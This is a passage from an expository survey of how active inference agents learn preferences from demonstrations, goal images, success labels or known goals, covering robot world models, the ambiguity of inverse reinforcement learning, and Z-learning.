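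If a drive in MountainCar takes 100 to 200 steps, the 5,000 pairs of expert data correspond to 25 to 50 drives, whereas Çatal and colleagues used five. A local preference needs examples from every situation the agent is likely to meet, but it guides the agent at every step of the task.

One comparison replaced the local preference with a global one. Some of the three problems test this difference more than others. In CartPole, the agent starts close to the preferred observation, an upright pole near the centre of the track, and only has to stay there. A global preference already penalises most mistakes as soon as they occur. In MountainCar, the agent has to move away from the goal first, and the global preference fails while the local one gives the agent credit for backing up. Acrobot also requires swings in both directions before the pendulum can rise.

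Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from demonstrations. The first was behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from each observation. It needs a record of those actions, and its errors tend to compound. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how small mistakes lead a robot into situations absent from the demonstrations, where it makes larger mistakes. If a driver trained this way makes an error in 1% of steps, it has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one.

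An agent with a learned preference also practises in the environment, so it can discover the consequences of its mistakes and learn to return to the expert's path. This practice requires extra interaction that behavioural cloning doesn't need. The preference model must also give sensible scores in situations the expert never encountered, and the expert's data doesn't ensure that it will. If the model happens to assign a high density to an unfamiliar transition, the agent will learn to seek it out.

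The other comparison was with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the expert follows each trajectory with a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward. The method searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. The usual procedure is to guess a reward function, work out how an agent would behave under it, compare that behaviour with the expert's, and revise the guess. Prior preference learning fits the preference directly to the expert's observations, so the agent solves the control problem only once.

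Shin and colleagues conclude from these experiments that rewards based on expected free energy are a possible approach to inverse reinforcement learning. The results support this for problems with a few measurements per observation, but they don't show that the same density model would work on camera images.

### Why the epistemic term made little difference

Shin and colleagues also ran the agent without the epistemic term, and its performance hardly changed. Two years earlier, Millidge had found the same on CartPole, in 20 trials of 15,000 episodes each, and also on Acrobot and a spacecraft-landing task. His agent did benefit from a different term that rewarded it for keeping its choice of actions random. Without that term, the agent ended up repeating a single action in some runs.

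Millidge suggested three explanations. The tasks were simple enough for random exploration to suffice. The network's estimates of expected free energy may have been too inaccurate for a small extra term to matter. The term also shrank quickly as the agent learned to predict the results of its actions. Long before the agent had learned to act well, the term was far smaller than the reward of 1 per step in CartPole.

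In the standard forms of all three of Shin and colleagues' problems, the agent observes the full state and each action has a single result. Once the agent can predict that result, it learns nothing new from an observation, and the epistemic term is zero. Only the log preference remains, as in the deterministic case that *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* works out. These experiments therefore tested the learned preference, but not whether epistemic value would help an agent that has to search for hidden information.

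## Learned preferences inside robot world models

In the standard forms of those control problems, the agent observes between two and six numbers at each step, whereas a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288. Shin and colleagues could fit a preference directly to the short lists of numbers their expert observed, but a robot with a camera first has to work out which parts of the image matter. It may also receive no reward until it finishes the task.

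In *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule*, Noel, van Hoof and Millidge (2021) derived a preference from reward instead of from an expert. Their agent learned a utility between −1 and 1 for each state, based on the rewards that might follow it, so it also came to prefer states on the way to the goal. The agent needs no demonstrator, but it has to find a reward before it can learn from it.

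To handle images, researchers gave their agents neural world models. The systems below use versions of the recurrent state-space model, which keeps a memory of past events and a compact state for the present. The model predicts each new state from the previous state and action, then corrects the prediction when the next image arrives. Once trained, it can run forward without images, so the agent can predict where its actions would lead. The agent then needs a way to score the predicted states.

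### Why pixels make a poor preference

Suppose a designer uses a goal image as the preferred observation. The image has 12,288 values between 0 and 1, and the preference for each is a bell curve centred on that value with a variance of 1. A ball three pixels wide and three high, in the wrong place, makes 54 values wrong, with 27 where the ball should be and 27 where it is. If each is off by 0.8, the log preference falls by 17 nats. Slightly brighter light that shifts every value by 0.1 lowers it by 61 nats, even when the ball is in the right place. The penalty for a misplaced ball is the same at four pixels from the target as at forty, so moving the ball from forty pixels away to four doesn't raise the log preference.

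Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, give the example of a goal behind a closed door. An agent standing at the door sees an image very different from the goal, although it is one action away. They also measured this mismatch between appearance and distance from the goal in Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm must put its tip inside a sphere. On a scale where the goal scored 1.00, a completely different pose scored 0.98, because the arm covers so little of the image.

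### Comparing learned features

Mazzaglia and colleagues replaced the comparison of pixels with a learned score, f(o, s), for how well an image o matches a state s. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the state, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. The networks learn to give high scores to images and states from the same moment and low scores to mismatched pairs. In the Reacher experiments, each state had 899 mismatched images, 29 from other moments in the same episode and 870 from other episodes. Because the networks only have to tell images apart, the world model no longer has to reconstruct them.

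When planning, the agent puts the goal image o* in place of the matching one and gives each imagined state the score

f(o*, s) − log( average of exp f(o′, s) ),

where the average runs over other images o′. Suppose a state scores 4 with the goal image and 0, 1 and 2 with three others. Its total is 2.7. A second state also scores 4 with the goal, but 4, 4 and 3 with the others, and its total is only 0.2. The agent therefore looks for states that match the goal and little else. It also receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied, but the objective has no separate term for information gain.

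On Reacher, the agent that compared pixels failed in every run, while the contrastive agent learned faster than Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that had a similar world model and was also given the reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues then replaced the plain background with moving video but left the old background in the goal image. The contrastive agent still succeeded, but Dreamer failed because its world model used its capacity to reconstruct the video.

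This method needs neither reward nor success labels, but someone has to provide the goal image. The agent learns how to measure closeness to that goal, and it can misjudge it. In a grid world where the goal was a green corner, the agent gave high scores to all four corners. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the goal may settle for the most similar state it knows.

Reconstruction and contrastive learning can also complement each other. Murata (2026) reports in *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems* that reconstruction tends to capture large structures such as the background, while contrastive learning picks out small objects. He and his co-workers combined the two objectives and varied their relative weight. On Reacher and a task that involves catching a ball in a cup, a mixture weighted heavily towards contrastive learning did best.

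### Goal images on real robots

Fujii, Isomura and Murata (2024), in *Real-World Robot Control Based on Contrastive Deep Active Inference With Demonstrations*, applied the contrastive method to a physical robot. They first trained a world model with a reward-free objective. They then trained one network to estimate expected free energy and another to choose actions that keep it low. Demonstrations by a person operating the robot remotely helped it learn how to act. According to a report published by JST, a Japanese science funding agency, the robot reached its target in 96% of attempts, compared with 71% for an earlier method.

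In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used a robot arm to move coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan. The designer sets the robot's preference as a bell curve over camera images, centred on a picture of the desired arrangement. People demonstrated eight kinds of movement, such as taking the lid off the pot or moving a ball from the dish to the pan. The robot learned from these recordings without reward or success labels.

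The robot's world model has a slow state, meant to represent where the balls and lid are, and a fast state for moment-to-moment detail. Another network compresses the demonstrated movements into 64 abstract actions, each lasting 50 time steps, or ten seconds. A third network predicts the slow state that would follow each abstract action. The robot can then score all 64 actions in 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds when it simulates every step. It carries out the action with the lowest expected free energy.

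The robot reached its goal in 71% of 164 trials. This fell to 51% without the division into slow and fast states, and to 37% without the network for abstract predictions. A diffusion policy, which generates movements directly from the recent images and the goal image, succeeded in 24%. Most of the system's failures came from its world model. The model sometimes predicted that a ball would arrive at the target even though the gripper had picked up nothing, so the robot had the right goal but chose a useless action.

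Fujii and Murata also had to set the precision of the preference by hand. In one test, the goal was to move a blue ball out of the pan, and the closed pot might contain a red one. With a precision γ of 100, the robot gave a better score to moving the blue ball. With γ at 0.0001, it gave a better score to opening the lid, because looking inside would give it more information. Their scores imply epistemic values of about 4.7 nats for moving the ball and 6.3 for opening the lid, and squared distances from the goal image of about 421 and 1,450. The choice should therefore switch when γ is near 0.0015, which a designer could hardly guess in advance. They did not test whether looking inside the pot would help the robot complete a task.

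On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of household-like tasks, Fujii and Murata's system opened or closed a drawer in 94% of trials but never switched a light bulb on or off. The diffusion policy switched the bulb in 53% of trials. Switching the bulb changes few pixels, so the system's preference over images may partly explain its failure, but Fujii and Murata did not test this. Demonstrations teach this robot what it can do and what would happen as a result, but they do not change its preference.

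### R-AIF: learning from success and failure

A goal image is impractical when the goal changes from episode to episode, such as when a robot must push an object to a new place each time. In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to supply the goals. It takes the current camera image and predicts the states that should come next for the episode to succeed. Like the local preference of Shin and colleagues, it leaves out actions, but it applies to inferred states instead of raw observations. The agent can also decode these predictions into images, so an engineer can see what it is aiming for at each step.

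The preference model learns from a small set of demonstrations and from the agent's own attempts. At the end of each episode, the agent gives every step a preference rate, ρ. In a successful episode, the rate is positive. It is highest at the moment of success and smaller for earlier steps. In a failed episode, the rate is negative and strongest at the end. If the rate shrank by a tenth with each step back, a state 20 steps before success would receive 12% of the full rate.

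Let s be the world model's state for an image and ŝ the preference model's state for the same image. The preference model minimises

−ρ sim(ŝ, s),

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A success pulls ŝ towards s, and a failure pushes it away. When ρ is positive, the model also learns to predict its next state, so it only learns to continue sequences that ended well.

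The preference rate assigns credit and blame crudely. If a robot carries a block almost to its target and then drops it, the good steps just before the mistake receive some of the strongest negative rates. Successful episodes that pass through the same states can correct this, but the agent has to achieve them first.

For each imagined step, the agent adds the predicted reward to the similarity between its imagined state and the preferred one. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the reward was −1 at every step until the robot reached the goal, and 0 once it had. Until it first succeeds, an agent therefore gets the same reward whatever it does. The similarity can range from −1 to 1, so the agent can use it to prefer one failed attempt over another before it has ever succeeded.

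The rest of R-AIF's score differs from the standard expected free energy. It subtracts the information the agent expects to gain about its model's parameters, so the agent prefers actions whose results it can already predict. A small bonus for unpredictable future states has the opposite effect. As a result, the agent explores cautiously around the preferred path.

Nguyen and colleagues tested R-AIF on 16 tasks: MountainCar from images, 13 tasks from Meta-World and two from robosuite, another robot simulator. Reinforcement learning agents that had trained with full knowledge of the state provided the demonstrations, about 22 episodes for MountainCar, six for each Meta-World task and 40 for each robosuite task. Over four runs per task, R-AIF succeeded more often than DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, on nine tasks and equally often on the other seven. The largest difference was in opening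 a door in robosuite, where R-AIF reached a 100% success rate and DreamerV3 never succeeded. On four of the easier tasks, both always succeeded and DreamerV3 earned slightly more reward.

These results show that R-AIF can learn when reward is rare, but they don't isolate the effect of the preference. In MountainCar, DreamerV3 had to find its first successes by random exploration, while R-AIF began with examples. R-AIF also used a term that encouraged it to repeat recorded actions. R-AIF needs both reward and success labels, and the learned preference adds guidance between rewards.

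### Preference regret

In April 2026, Nguyen and colleagues presented MYOE ("master your own expertise"), a system that needs only five expert episodes per task. It runs two models in parallel on the same memory. The representation model is an ordinary world model, which predicts the robot's next state from its present state and action. The preference model predicts the next preferred state from the previous one and a goal, and does not use the action. The goal can be an instruction in words, an image or a list of numbers that the system learns.

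Both models learn from the same experience, but a mask controls what reaches the preference model. Each time step has a mask value m of 1 if it belongs to a successful episode and 0 if it doesn't. The preference model's training error is

m × [ KL( corrected preferred state ‖ predicted preferred state ) + distance( preferred state, actual state ) ].

The first part trains it to predict the next preferred state, and the second keeps that state close to the one the robot was in when it succeeded. When m is 0, the whole expression is 0. The representation model still learns from failures, since it has to predict their results too.

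R-AIF pushes its preferences away from failed episodes. MYOE ignores failed episodes, so a near miss can neither damage nor improve its preference. It gives every step of a successful episode full weight, so if the expert shakes the arm before picking up a block, the shaking becomes part of the preferred trajectory. MYOE also learns from the agent's own successes, so its preference can move away from the expert's habits as the agent finds other ways to succeed.

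Successful episodes may take different routes to the same goal, such as left or right around an obstacle. A single prediction could average them, like the single bell curve in the MountainCar example. MYOE therefore makes several predictions and combines them using weights that depend on the goal. It also receives a bonus for keeping the combined prediction varied, so that one route doesn't replace the others.

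It combines the predictions in a weighted average, which could bring the original problem back. Suppose one coordinate of the preferred state is −1 for the left-hand route and +1 for the right-hand one. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give −0.9, which is close to the left-hand route, but equal weights give 0, which matches neither route. The weights depend only on the goal, so they stay the same even after the robot has started to go left. The separate predictions can still respond to the robot's situation through the shared memory.

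### The training signal

The agent imagines a sequence of actions and, alongside it, a preferred trajectory. It predicts a reward for each: r_o for the state it would reach and r_p for the preferred state. The preference regret is the shortfall, r_p − r_o. The signal for each imagined step is

R = r_o − (r_p − r_o) + αH,

where H is the entropy of the predicted state and α is about 0.0003. If the agent expects a reward of 0.2 and the preferred trajectory promises 0.9, the regret is 0.7 and the signal, without the entropy bonus, is −0.5. If the agent expects 0.9 and the preferred trajectory only 0.5, the regret is negative and the signal rises to 1.3. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the agent will therefore follow good demonstrations and depart from poor ones.

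Collecting the terms gives R = 2r_o − r_p + αH. Suppose the agent compares two sequences of actions from the same starting point, with expected rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. It predicts the preferred trajectory from the goal and its memory at the start, so r_p is the same for both, say 0.9. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the signals are −0.5 and 0.3, and the second sequence scores higher, as it would on reward alone. The regret therefore affects the choice only by doubling the weight of reward relative to the entropy bonus. However, r_p may differ between the sequences if the imagined actions alter the memory that the agent uses to predict it.

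The regret also compares rewards rather than states, so it is zero whenever both paths have the same expected reward, even if the robot is far from the preferred trajectory. Equal expected rewards are likely when rewards come only at the end. R-AIF avoids this problem by comparing the states themselves.

The preference can still influence MYOE through the network that chooses actions. This network receives the preferred state as an input, so the robot can learn to treat that state as a target that moves ahead of it. Nguyen and colleagues also penalise the network when its actions differ from the expert's in the five demonstration episodes, so these episodes directly affect the robot's behaviour.

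### Results from five demonstrations

The simulated tests covered 32 tasks: 26 from Meta-World, four in a kitchen and two from robosuite. The robots received images and other state information, and were rewarded only for success. Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent the same demonstrations. To make these harder to copy, they added noise to the robot's actions in the kitchen and changed the goal in every episode of the other tasks. They trained each agent four times per task, for a million steps each time.

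MYOE succeeded in an average of 88% of its final test episodes across the 32 tasks. DreamerV3 with behavioural cloning reached 52%. Three systems that cloned both the expert's actions and those from their own successful episodes averaged between 34% and 44%. Two systems built on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed at about 10% or below. On the 12 tasks where DreamerV3 with cloning scored 2% or less, MYOE averaged 71%.

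MYOE reached at least 97% on 23 tasks, but only 8% on inserting a peg, 30% on kicking a ball into a goal and 36% on reaching a given point. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the football task is hard partly because small objects cover too few pixels for the model to track well. R-AIF had scored 100% on Meta-World's reaching task, but it trained for three times as many steps and its successes were counted during training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

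On physical robots, each agent learned from 125 episodes and five short, deliberately flawed demonstrations. MYOE succeeded 89% of the time at picking up a block, compared with 78% to 81% for the three alternatives. In a reaching task on another arm, MYOE had a success rate of 34% and PPO with cloning had 29%. The reaching results each had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points over four trials, so the difference is too small to establish an advantage.

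MYOE needs the environment's reward to train its reward predictions and a success label to set the mask. Its preference adds information about the intermediate states of successful episodes. Nguyen and colleagues report no ablations (retraining the system with one component removed), so the size of that contribution is unknown. One useful test would be to withhold the preferred state from the network that chooses actions while keeping the demonstrations and the penalty for departing from the expert. Another would be to remove only the regret, though judging from the algebra, this might make little difference.

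## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about preferences

The argument for learning preferences from an expert is that the expert acts on its preferences, so its observations reflect them, and a distribution fitted to those observations describes what the expert prefers. An agent can perform a task well even if this argument fails, but the failure matters when the agent has to act somewhere new, or when someone uses the learned preference to find out what the expert wanted.

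### From what an expert sees to what it wants

Experts act on their beliefs as well as their preferences, and their beliefs can be wrong. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour, Rawat and Rust (2026) discuss a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and co-workers, who argue that servers play suboptimally because they misjudge their chances. An observer who assumed that the players knew their chances would have to attribute the same serves to odd preferences, such as a fondness for one side of the court.

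An expert's observations also depend on the layout of the environment. Suppose an expert walks from an office to a kitchen through the only corridor, and spends one of ten recorded steps in the office, eight in the corridor and one in the kitchen. A distribution fitted to all ten steps gives the corridor a probability of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.1. An agent with this preference does best to stop in the corridor, because one step in the office and nine in the corridor have a total risk of 4.31 nats, compared with 6.39 for the expert's own walk. If a door joined the office directly to the kitchen, the same expert would spend nine steps in the kitchen, and the fit would give the kitchen 0.9 even though the expert's goal had not changed.

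The local preference of Shin and colleagues, which describes the next observation given the current one, removes this fault if the agent can see how far along the corridor it is. The expert's next position is then always one step closer to the kitchen. But the fault returns if every part of the corridor looks the same. Seven of the expert's eight steps from the corridor end in the corridor, so the agent loses 0.13 nats by staying there and 2.08 nats by entering the kitchen.

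A local preference also reproduces the expert's accidents. If the expert falls at an icy corner one time in five, the fitted preference gives a fall there a probability of 0.2. An agent that never falls then has a risk of 0.22 nats, while one that falls as often as the expert matches the preference exactly and has a risk of zero. Without the epistemic term, which Shin and colleagues left out in one variant, the agent that never falls scores better, with a loss of 0.22 nats compared with 0.50. But the preference still ranks a fall above anything the expert never did. If a dry path beside the ice has a probability of 0.001 because the expert never used it, the preference gives a fall 200 times the probability of taking the dry path.

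Experts also seek out some observations only for the information they provide, as when a traveller consults a map. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) describes a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue at the foot that shows which arm holds it. The subject must stay in the first arm it enters. Its log preference is +4 for the reward, −4 for an empty arm and 0 for everything else, including the cue. With two moves, its best plan is to read the cue and then enter the arm it indicates.

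If the cue and the reward are fully reliable, the subject's observations after the start are split equally between them. A distribution fitted to these observations makes the cue and the reward equally desirable, although the subject prefers the reward about 55 times as strongly. An agent with the fitted preference would count the cue's value twice, once as a preferred outcome and once as information. With a local preference, it would favour visiting the cue even when it already knew where the reward was, whereas the subject would go straight to the reward.

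Researchers can avoid this error by fitting the subject's choices instead of its observations. In Schwartenbeck and Friston's approach, the researcher specifies how the maze works, calculates how an active inference agent would choose under different preferences, and looks for the preferences that make the subject's choices most probable. The researcher can then explain visits to the cue without assuming that the subject likes cues. However, the researcher has to know what the subject believes about the maze.

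### Many rewards for one behaviour

A further ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the world works and the expert makes no mistakes. The problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is ill-posed because it has no unique answer. Even a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another.

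Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of equivalent rewards, which researchers construct by potential-based shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the true reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ E( h(s′) ) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Along any path, the agent gains a state's h when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Only the h of the starting state is left over, and since this is the same for every path, the best path stays the best.

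In the office building, suppose the true reward is 1 for moving from the corridor to the kitchen and 0 for every other move. The corridor counts as a single step, and δ is 0.9. If h is 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the altered reward is 4.5 for entering the corridor and −4 for leaving it for the kitchen. The whole walk is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as under the true reward. An observer who recovered this altered reward might conclude that the expert liked entering corridors and disliked kitchens.

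The two rewards are equivalent only while the building stays the same. Suppose the observer stores the shaped reward as a table, with one number for each state and action, and someone then bricks up the corridor. Walking towards it now leaves the agent in the office, but the table still gives 4.5 for the attempt. The agent can collect 4.5 repeatedly by walking into the wall, although the true reward for doing so is zero.

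Justin Fu and co-workers found a similar failure in 2018 with a simulated four-legged ant. They trained it from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. Rawat and Rust report that a method whose learned reward depended on the original dynamics failed completely. Another method learned the reward and h as separate functions, and the ant developed a new crawling gait using that reward. Fu and co-workers proved that this separation recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if every action has a single result and the reward depends only on the state.

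### Does fitting a density solve the problem?

Shin and colleagues conclude that their method makes inverse reinforcement learning "free from an ill-posed state". Fitting a density does have a definite answer, since with enough data and a flexible model, the fitted preference approaches the frequencies with which the expert moves from one observation to the next. But these frequencies only describe the expert's behaviour, and the problem is ill-posed because the same behaviour can have more than one explanation.

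The link to shaping is exact in a simple case. Suppose the agent observes the full state, and each action leads to a different next observation and never fails. The probability of the expert's next observation then equals the probability of its action, π(a|s), so the log preference is log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust use this very quantity as an example of a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly and is still wrong. If the expert chooses by a softmax with a precision of 1,

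log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + δ E( V(s′) ) − V(s),

where V(s) is the total reward the expert can expect from state s onwards, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This is the shaping formula with V in place of h. The local preference for a move therefore includes the value of everything the expert expects to follow from it.

That helps in MountainCar but can mislead the agent elsewhere. If an expert takes the left road nine times out of ten because it leads to a bridge, the agent learns to prefer the left road by 2.2 nats. If the bridge closes, an expert who knows of the closure will turn right, but the agent will still prefer the left road.

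Every method of inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards. The rule that Shin and colleagues use is easy to compute. On MountainCar and CartPole, their agent outperformed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also needed many more episodes. The maximum entropy version they tested requires a discrete list of states, and it failed to learn Acrobot. Behavioural cloning did about as well as their method on MountainCar and better on CartPole. Each agent acted in the same environment as the expert, so these tests couldn't show whether it had learned the expert's goals or only the expert's habits.

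### The complete class theorem

A difference in beliefs can also offset a difference in preferences and lead to the same behavior. Two people are deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which takes one unit of effort. One thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 and considers getting wet as bad as 3 units of effort. The other thinks the probability is 0.1 and considers getting wet as bad as 15 units. For both, the expected harm of leaving the umbrella at home is 1.5 units, more than the effort of carrying it, so both carry it and an observer can't tell them apart.

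Active inference researchers often discuss what demonstrations can reveal about preferences using the complete class theorem, a result from statistical decision theory. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, every admissible rule is the best choice for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, point out that this pair need not be unique.

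Seeing someone carry an umbrella doesn't reveal whether they think rain is likely or hate getting wet. One proposal for resolving this ambiguity is to replace the cost function with prior beliefs about how states will change, so that the person expects to stay dry and acts accordingly. This leaves one quantity to infer instead of two, but it still doesn't reveal which explanation is correct. Agents that plan with expected free energy keep their predictions separate from their preferences, so the ambiguity remains for them.

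Other researchers use the theorem to show that active inference applies widely. In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022), Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston argue from it that a network which minimises a cost function implicitly performs Bayesian inference under some generative model. Da Costa and colleagues similarly conclude that any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies their physical assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some pair of prediction and preference models. Both results establish that a suitable model exists, but not that it is unique.

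*Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that the theorem could seem to permit "just so" stories, explanations that someone can fit to any behaviour after the fact. It replies that the theorem lets clinicians characterise a patient fully by their prior beliefs, assuming the patient is an ideal Bayesian observer. This may be a useful way to summarise behaviour, but two patients who act alike for different reasons could receive the same summary, and the clinician would need other evidence to distinguish them.

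### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, encountered this ambiguity when they fitted an active inference agent to data from human drivers. A driver who stays close to the car ahead may want a small gap or may expect the gap to widen. Wei and colleagues call the model's parameters "fundamentally unidentifiable" from the drivers' accelerations alone.

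Their data came from drone recordings of a 175-metre stretch of highway in China, from which they selected 1,254 examples of car following with an average length of 14 seconds. The agent observed the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed, and how fast the car's image was growing. It sorted these observations into 20 hidden states and planned up to three seconds ahead. Wei and colleagues fitted its beliefs and preferences together by maximising

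log P( driver's actions ) + λ log P( driver's observations ),

with a further penalty to stop the model from treating its observations as extremely noisy. The first term favours parameters that explain how the drivers acted, and the second favours a world model that predicts what they saw. If two explanations fit the actions equally well, the one with the more accurate world model wins. They tried λ values of 0.2, 1 and 4 and chose 1 as the best compromise between the two aims.

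The agent was trained 15 times from different random starting points. It predicted the accelerations of new drivers in the same lanes better than a standard rule-based model and two neural networks trained by behavioural cloning. On 100 recordings from the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense, it matched the networks and beat the rule-based model. When the models controlled a simulated car, one of the networks stayed closest to the human trajectories and the agent came second.

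The agent learned to prefer most strongly a gap of about 18 metres and no difference in speed from the car in front, but it still hit that car in some of the simulated drives. In the crash that Wei and colleagues examined, the agent began to brake correctly but then failed to detect how close a collision was, because the human drivers it learned from had never crashed. When the researchers kept the learned preference but replaced the learned world model with simple physics, the new agent avoided every crash in the same scenarios, although it strayed far from the human trajectories more often.

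They could make this change because they modelled beliefs and preferences separately, and the result suggests that the preference is useful beyond the model it was learned with. But it doesn't prove that the drivers wanted a gap of 18 metres. In dense traffic, that may be all the room they could get, so the fit might partly repeat the mistake of the corridor example. Fitting another agent to the less crowded lanes could help check this, though drivers may also want a longer gap at higher speeds.

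In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) apply a similar method to simulated control tasks, using only recorded demonstrations. They jointly estimate the expert's reward and internal model of the environment. Without a prior on the accuracy of that model, the fit can make the expert's actions look valuable either by raising their estimated reward or by making the model too optimistic about their results. The prior again has a weight λ, which represents how accurate the researcher believes the expert's model to be. They say the prior reduces the ambiguity "to some extent".

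A large λ also makes the learner more cautious. It forces the model to be accurate in situations the expert has visited. Elsewhere the data constrain the model little, and the fitting procedure lowers the value the learner can expect. The learner therefore trains against pessimistic predictions about unfamiliar situations. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the algorithms outperformed the leading methods for inverse reinforcement learning from recorded data.

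Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner's performance can fall short of the expert's. If the learner looks about 100 steps ahead, the limit multiplies its error in predicting the expert's actions by 100. For errors in the world model, the factor grows with the square of the horizon, to 10,000 in this example, so an accurate model is especially important. But the limit applies to performance measured with the estimated reward, and it doesn't guarantee that the expert had this reward.

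Both methods depend on an assumption about how well the expert understands the world. If λ is large and the expert is mistaken, the fitted preferences will tend to reflect the mistake. A driver who overestimates how well their brakes work would then seem to prefer driving close to other cars.

### Data that narrow the ambiguity

An observer can rule out some explanations by watching the expert in a different environment. If the expert stops using the corridor once there is a door to the kitchen, it probably didn't like the corridor itself. If it ignores the cue in the maze once it knows where the reward is, it wanted the cue only for information. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and co-workers that two environments are enough to identify a reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. The expert must want the same things in both environments and understand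 how each one works. If the data are limited and the environments differ only slightly, the estimated reward can still be very inaccurate.

Knowing something about a person's preferences makes it easier to infer their beliefs, and vice versa. Anderson and co-workers could infer the tennis players' beliefs because they could reasonably assume the players wanted to win, though they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Reported beliefs could similarly help researchers infer preferences. If someone carrying an umbrella puts the chance of rain at one in ten, getting wet must bother them at least ten times as much as carrying the umbrella. If they start leaving it at home when the chance falls below one in 15, getting wet bothers them about 15 times as much. Researchers could likewise ask drivers how they expect the gap ahead to change over the next three seconds.

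People may report their beliefs inaccurately, and in multi-step tasks even perfect knowledge of their beliefs does not determine the shaping function h. An observer can remove this ambiguity by assuming a reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which Peter Lee and co-workers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and measured the appeal of reading on relative to it. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even if they reproduce the readers' behaviour perfectly.

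Myrto Kalouptsidi and co-workers have shown that certain predictions about how people would behave under changed conditions are the same under every reward that fits the data. An observer can therefore make those predictions without knowing which reward is correct.

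## Learning preferences from a known goal or a user's feedback

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still know where it should end, or recognise when an agent is getting closer. Something outside the agent still determines what counts as good. If the agent knows the goal, it can work out which other states are worth reaching on the way. Otherwise, it can infer the goal from a person's judgements.

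### Spreading a goal over the states that lead to it

An agent whose preference covers only the goal has to plan all the way to it, because it rates every other state as equally bad. Torresan and colleagues avoided this by writing intermediate goals by hand. An agent can learn something similar with Z-learning, a method from control theory that Todorov introduced in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* in 2006.

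Todorov starts from how the world would change if the agent did nothing. These passive dynamics take it from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x). The agent can substitute other probabilities, u(x′|x), but it pays for the difference. Each step costs

q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. The agent can make an unlikely transition more likely, but it can't produce one that is impossible under p.

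Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost of getting from x to the goal. The desirability of x is z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is 1 at the goal and approaches 0 as the goal becomes more costly to reach. Finding v normally means searching for the best action in every state. Here the best u(x′|x) is simply proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′), and substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′),

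where the sum runs over the possible next states. To get a state's desirability, the agent averages the desirability of the states that would follow under the passive dynamics, then reduces it by the cost of the step. The equation is linear, so a computer can solve it for all states at once.

Take a corridor with three states: the far end, the middle and the goal. Each step costs 1. Unguided motion from the middle goes left or right with probability ½, and from the far end it stays put or goes right with probability ½. Since exp(−1) is about 0.368,

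z(far) = 0.368 × ( ½ z(far) + ½ z(middle) ),

z(middle) = 0.368 × ( ½ z(far) + ½ ).

The solution is 0.043 for the far end and 0.192 for the middle, with the goal at 1. Dividing each value by their total gives the preference (0.035, 0.155, 0.810). An agent at the far end now prefers the middle to its present position by 1.49 nats, which equals the difference in remaining cost, so it can choose well by looking only one step ahead.

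If the agent knows neither p nor q, it can estimate desirability from experience. After each step from x to x′, it updates its estimate ẑ by

ẑ(x) ← (1 − η) ẑ(x) + η exp(−q) ẑ(x′),

where q is the cost it has just observed and η is a learning rate that falls over time. Suppose the estimates start at 0 everywhere except the goal, and η is 0.5. A first step from the middle to the goal raises the middle's estimate to 0.184. A later step from the far end to the middle raises the far end's to 0.034. Desirability thus spreads backwards from the goal. In Todorov's tests on grids, Z-learning matched Q-learning on a small problem and learned faster on a larger one, partly because it stores one number per state instead of one per state and action. He had built these problems to fit his assumptions.

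The update also assumes that the steps follow the passive dynamics. An agent that always walked straight to the goal would learn desirabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1, which leave out the cost of steering. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, weights each sample by p(x′|x)/u(x′|x) to correct for this, but the agent then needs to know p.

### Turning desirability into a preference

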